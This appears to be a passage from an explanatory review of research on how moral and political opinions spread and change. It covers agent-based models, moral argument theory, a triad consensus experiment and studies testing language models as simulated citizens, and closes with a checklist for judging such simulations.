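However, the match is weaker than it looks. The model can't predict which side a population will favour, so the researchers compared each survey result with both the simulated opinions and their mirror image, and kept the better match. The model reproduces how opinions of coal are spread out, but doesn't predict that people dislike coal. The researchers also chose two settings separately for each technology. Banisch and Shamon warn that other models might fit these data equally well. They also have no measurements of how opinions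 changed over weeks, so they propose questioning participants again some weeks after the experiment.

In these simulations, a steady supply of balanced news sometimes made opposing camps form at lower levels of bias. Giving everyone both sides of a debate may therefore not prevent polarisation.

### Agents with five moral concerns

Nestor Caticha and Renato Vicente compared a model of moral debate with survey data in *Agent-based Social Psychology*. Each agent has five weights, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For simplicity, the agents all discuss one average issue, which also has a number for each concern. To form an opinion, an agent multiplies each weight by the issue's number for that concern and adds up the results. The agent approves if the total is positive and disapproves if it is negative.

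Agents adjust their weights to reduce the discomfort of disagreeing with their neighbours. One setting controls the strength of peer pressure, and another, δ, controls whom agents learn from. At δ = 0 they learn only from neighbours who disagree with them, and at δ = 1 they learn just as much from neighbours who agree. The idea comes partly from a study of brain activity in which self-described liberals reacted more strongly than conservatives when they had to break a habit.

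Strong peer pressure or a high δ draws agents towards the same mix of concerns. Caticha and Vicente assume that this shared mix weighs all five concerns equally, and they score each agent by how close its own mix is to this one. An agent that weighs all five equally scores 1, and one that gives equal weight to care and fairness and none to the other three scores 0.63.

Caticha and Vicente compared these scores with questionnaires from 14,250 US citizens who had placed themselves on a political scale. Conservatives scored higher than liberals on average, and their scores were closer together. Simulated groups with a higher δ showed the same pattern. They conclude that political differences in moral values may arise from interactions among people who treat agreement and novelty differently.

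Only part of the match between the model and the questionnaire data is evidence for this. The researchers chose the δ for each political group that reproduced its average score, so the averages were bound to agree. They did not tune the spread of the scores, so the narrower spread among conservatives is a better test of the model. But nobody measured δ in the people who answered the questionnaires, or observed them debating. The model would also work with any other shared mix of concerns, and its conformist agents resemble conservatives only because the researchers assumed that the shared mix gives every concern equal weight.

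Caticha and Vicente claim to make only qualitative predictions, some of them testable. For example, greater peer pressure, perhaps from an outside threat, should make a liberal group's values look more conservative.

### Why moral opinion moves in one direction

The questionnaires record moral opinions at a single point in time, but those opinions change. Over the past fifty years, acceptance of homosexuality has risen quickly in the United States and Britain, acceptance of sex before marriage has risen more slowly, and acceptance of the death penalty has fallen. Moral argument theory explains such trends by the kinds of argument people find persuasive.

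The theory distinguishes individualising arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, from binding arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. It assumes that moral liberals respond only to individualising arguments, while moral conservatives respond equally to both kinds. On any issue, the opinion that is easier to defend with individualising arguments has an "argument advantage". Accepting gay marriage has one, because people usually defend it by appealing to fairness and liberty and oppose it by appealing to purity and authority.

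Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) measured this advantage in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* by asking 215 people which arguments could justify each side of various issues. The score uses four kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If somebody chooses fairness and harm for "yes" but only liberty for "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Average scores for 27 issues ranged from −0.24 to 0.28.

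Liberals' and conservatives' scores were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* likewise reports that in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil, people on opposite sides of an issue largely agree about which arguments support which side. So the score does not simply reflect which opinion respondents prefer.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the formal model. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, c the share of conservatives who do, and m the share of the whole population. The size of the advantage is a, between 0 and 1. In each round, a person has a chance r of hearing somebody's argument and being open to changing their mind. Then

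change in l = r × [(1 − l) × m − (1 − a) × l × (1 − m)]

change in c = r × (m − c)

In the first formula, (1 − l) × m represents liberals who don't hold the advantaged opinion and hear an argument for it. The other product represents liberals who hold it and hear an argument against it, which is less likely to sway them. Conservatives move towards the average of the whole population.

Suppose half the population is liberal, half of each group accepts gay marriage, a is 0.5 and r is 0.1. After one round, acceptance has risen to 51.25% among liberals but is still 50% among conservatives. In the next round conservatives begin to follow, reaching 50.06%.

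These equations leave out chance. Under them, as long as at least one person holds the advantaged opinion at first, opinions stop changing only when everyone holds it. Early events can delay this outcome but not alter it, so there is no path dependence.

### Testing moral argument theory

The first large test, in 2019, used 44 years of US polling. Opinions with an argument advantage became more popular among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a bigger advantage spread faster. Eriksson and colleagues add that the advantage predicted very accurately which opinions were more popular among liberals. They also say that later work used it to predict changes from one poll to the next.

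In 2025 Strimling and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues, using survey data from 94 societies. They measured argument advantages in Greece and the United States in a preregistered study. An issue's argument advantage predicted the direction and speed of global change on that issue. The effect was stronger in societies where people rely more on individualising arguments. Estimates for single countries were very noisy, and some rested on just two surveys, so the researchers pooled countries to estimate global trends.

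Trends in polls can't show that arguments caused them, because growing wealth or education might also make people care more about individual freedom and so favour the same opinions. Eriksson and colleagues looked more closely at the proposed cause. They found that US liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions, especially on issues where the argument advantage was large, while conservatives showed little such pattern. But the pattern among liberals may arise because committed liberals talk about politics more.

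Jansson and Strimling (2025) avoid that problem with an experiment, reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. They gave 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues. As the theory assumes, individualising arguments could sway people across the political spectrum, while binding arguments could sway conservatives. Replication by other researchers would be valuable, because earlier experiments had given mixed results and Strimling is an author of all the main tests described here.

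The theory could be right about where opinion is going without showing that opinion is improving. Its equations include how widely acceptable the arguments for an opinion are, but not whether the opinion is correct. A cruel opinion with an argument advantage would also spread to everyone. For example, people might defend a harmful way of farming as a matter of free choice. Someone who thinks loyalty and authority matter morally could accept every prediction and still regard the trend as a decline.

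A moral realist might reply that arguments which persuade everyone are a better guide to the truth than those which persuade only some people. This may be true, but it is a further philosophical claim that opinion polls cannot test.

### How three strangers reach agreement

Trends over decades reveal little about single conversations, which Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues studied in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019). Their participants were 3,288 people at a live event in Buenos Aires and 582 at another in Vancouver. Participants rated the acceptability of certain actions from 0 to 10 and reported how confident they were. One scenario was an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. In another, parents hiding from soldiers smothered their crying baby to save the rest of the family. Depending on the scenario, 34–56% of people rated the action 0 or 10.

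Participants then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a rating. They gained nothing by agreeing. In Buenos Aires, they gave a new private rating afterwards.

Groups agreed less often when their ratings were far apart. Navajas and colleagues also asked whether groups agree by majority or through a mediator. If two people usually win over the third, a group with ratings of 1, 8 and 9 should agree more easily than one with 1, 5 and 9. If the person in the middle brings the others together, the second group should agree more easily. Groups with more evenly spaced ratings, like 1, 5 and 9, agreed more often. Agreement was also more likely when the person in the middle was confident.

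In the experiment, the middle person's starting view had the most influence on the group's rating. This is evidence against the simplest update rule, in which Anna, Ben and Carl weigh all three views equally and Ben's position in the middle gives him no extra influence. Giving more weight to confident people does not explain the result either, since people in the middle were typically less confident. A better model would let a person's influence depend on how their view compares with the others'.

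The change in private ratings also depended on whether the group had agreed. In groups that agreed, when one extreme member's starting rating was a point higher, the other extreme member's new rating was about a third of a point higher. There was no such effect in groups that failed to agree.

To check that people weren't just having second thoughts, Navajas and colleagues had 98 students rate the scenarios twice, with an unrelated quiz in between. They then combined the answers into "virtual triads" of students who had never talked to each other. The effect didn't appear in these triads either.

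The group's average view became more extreme in 41% of debates and less extreme in 43%. The shifts toward moderation were larger, but discussion did not reliably make people more moderate. Private views may still converge whichever way the average moves. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that group members' private ratings of moral dilemmas differed less after they deliberated.

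The evidence about mediators is correlational, because nobody assigned confidence at random. Confident moderates may also be better listeners, for instance. Being in the middle of the scale also doesn't make a rating of 5 more likely to be right.

### Language models as simulated citizens

Language models can hold a discussion in ordinary language, so researchers have begun to use them as stand-ins for the public. These simulated citizens need to resemble real people, unlike groups of AI agents studied for their own sake. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models in this role in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

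The researchers first gave the models profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and had them answer eight policy questions from national surveys as each person. The answers from the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, differed from those of real people by an average of 29 percentage points when compared one demographic group at a time. For example, 56% of real respondents preferred tax relief for families to cash payments, but only 11% of the simulated ones did.

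The simulated citizens were also too similar to each other. On some questions in the original survey format, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers about 46% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people. Where real groups differed, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. Adding a life story to the basic demographic profile did not help.

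Jang and colleagues then had agents debate in groups of six, with three on each side at the start. The debates seemed to go well. The agents gave reasons, responded to one another more as the debate went on, and often changed their minds.

The researchers then repeated the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. The table shows the average number of GPT-6-sol's six agents that favoured the first option at the end.

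| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth, or the reverse | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Protect the environment by penalties or by voluntary effort | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapt to climate change first, or switch to renewables first | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Develop renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Expand childcare support or improve the curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
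| Support families through tax relief or cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ease home-loan limits or expand special housing provisions | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was small, with a margin of error within half an agent per group. Most of the apparent persuasion therefore did not require debate. Starting opinions also had little effect on six of the seven questions, where groups that began unanimous on either side ended up close to those that began evenly split.

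The agents did have some effect on one another. Individual groups differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the monologue. The difference was mostly on the question about penalties, the only one that had divided the simulated citizens fairly evenly. In an earlier experiment with a similar control, Fadel and colleagues found that discussion clearly reduced the diversity of AI agents' views. So the effect of discussion may depend on the model, the topic and what the researcher measures.

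About half the agents changed sides in ordinary debates. When one line in the first-round instructions told them which side they supported, the share fell to between 0 and 27%, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore change how open-minded simulated citizens appear by adding or removing that line.

### A real citizens' panel as the test

In 2017 a panel of South Koreans deliberated about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of the six models, Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, matched to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. The agents answered the question, read summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

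| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping it. Every model could give the real panel's recommendation when prompted directly, so a lack of information does not explain the difference. A close match at one stage could also be misleading. After reading the summaries, Qwen's agents were only two points from the real panel, but they had dropped from 89% to 61% while the real panel had risen slightly.

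The agents also gave little weight to one another's views. The researchers showed each agent the same argument against its position under different labels. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as coming from their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. A model in which people learn mainly from their peers would not describe these agents well.

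The comparison is not entirely fair to the simulation. The real panel's final session lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents had short summaries and three rounds. The researchers also had no record of how individual panellists changed their minds after the first survey. But these differences in format are also reasons why a short simulated debate may be a poor substitute for a real panel. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to find arguments for people to consider, although they have not tested whether the arguments represent what real groups think.

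### Checks for a published simulation

A reader can ask these questions of any simulation that claims to describe people:

- Did the researchers measure the update rule in people or choose it themselves? If they measured it, were the people and the topic similar to those in the simulation?
- Which settings did they adjust to fit the data? A match that they tuned for is weak evidence, and a match on something they left alone is stronger.
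- What happens when the agents cannot see one another? If the result is the same, influence between agents does not explain it.
- Does the model reproduce differences between individuals and groups, or only the overall average?
- Does it reproduce how opinions change, or only where they stand at one moment?
- Did the researchers make their prediction before seeing the data, and did they test a rival model on the same data?
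- Does the result survive small changes to the settings or, with language models, to the instructions?
- If the paper describes an outcome as better or worse, by what standard, and did the researchers choose it in advance?
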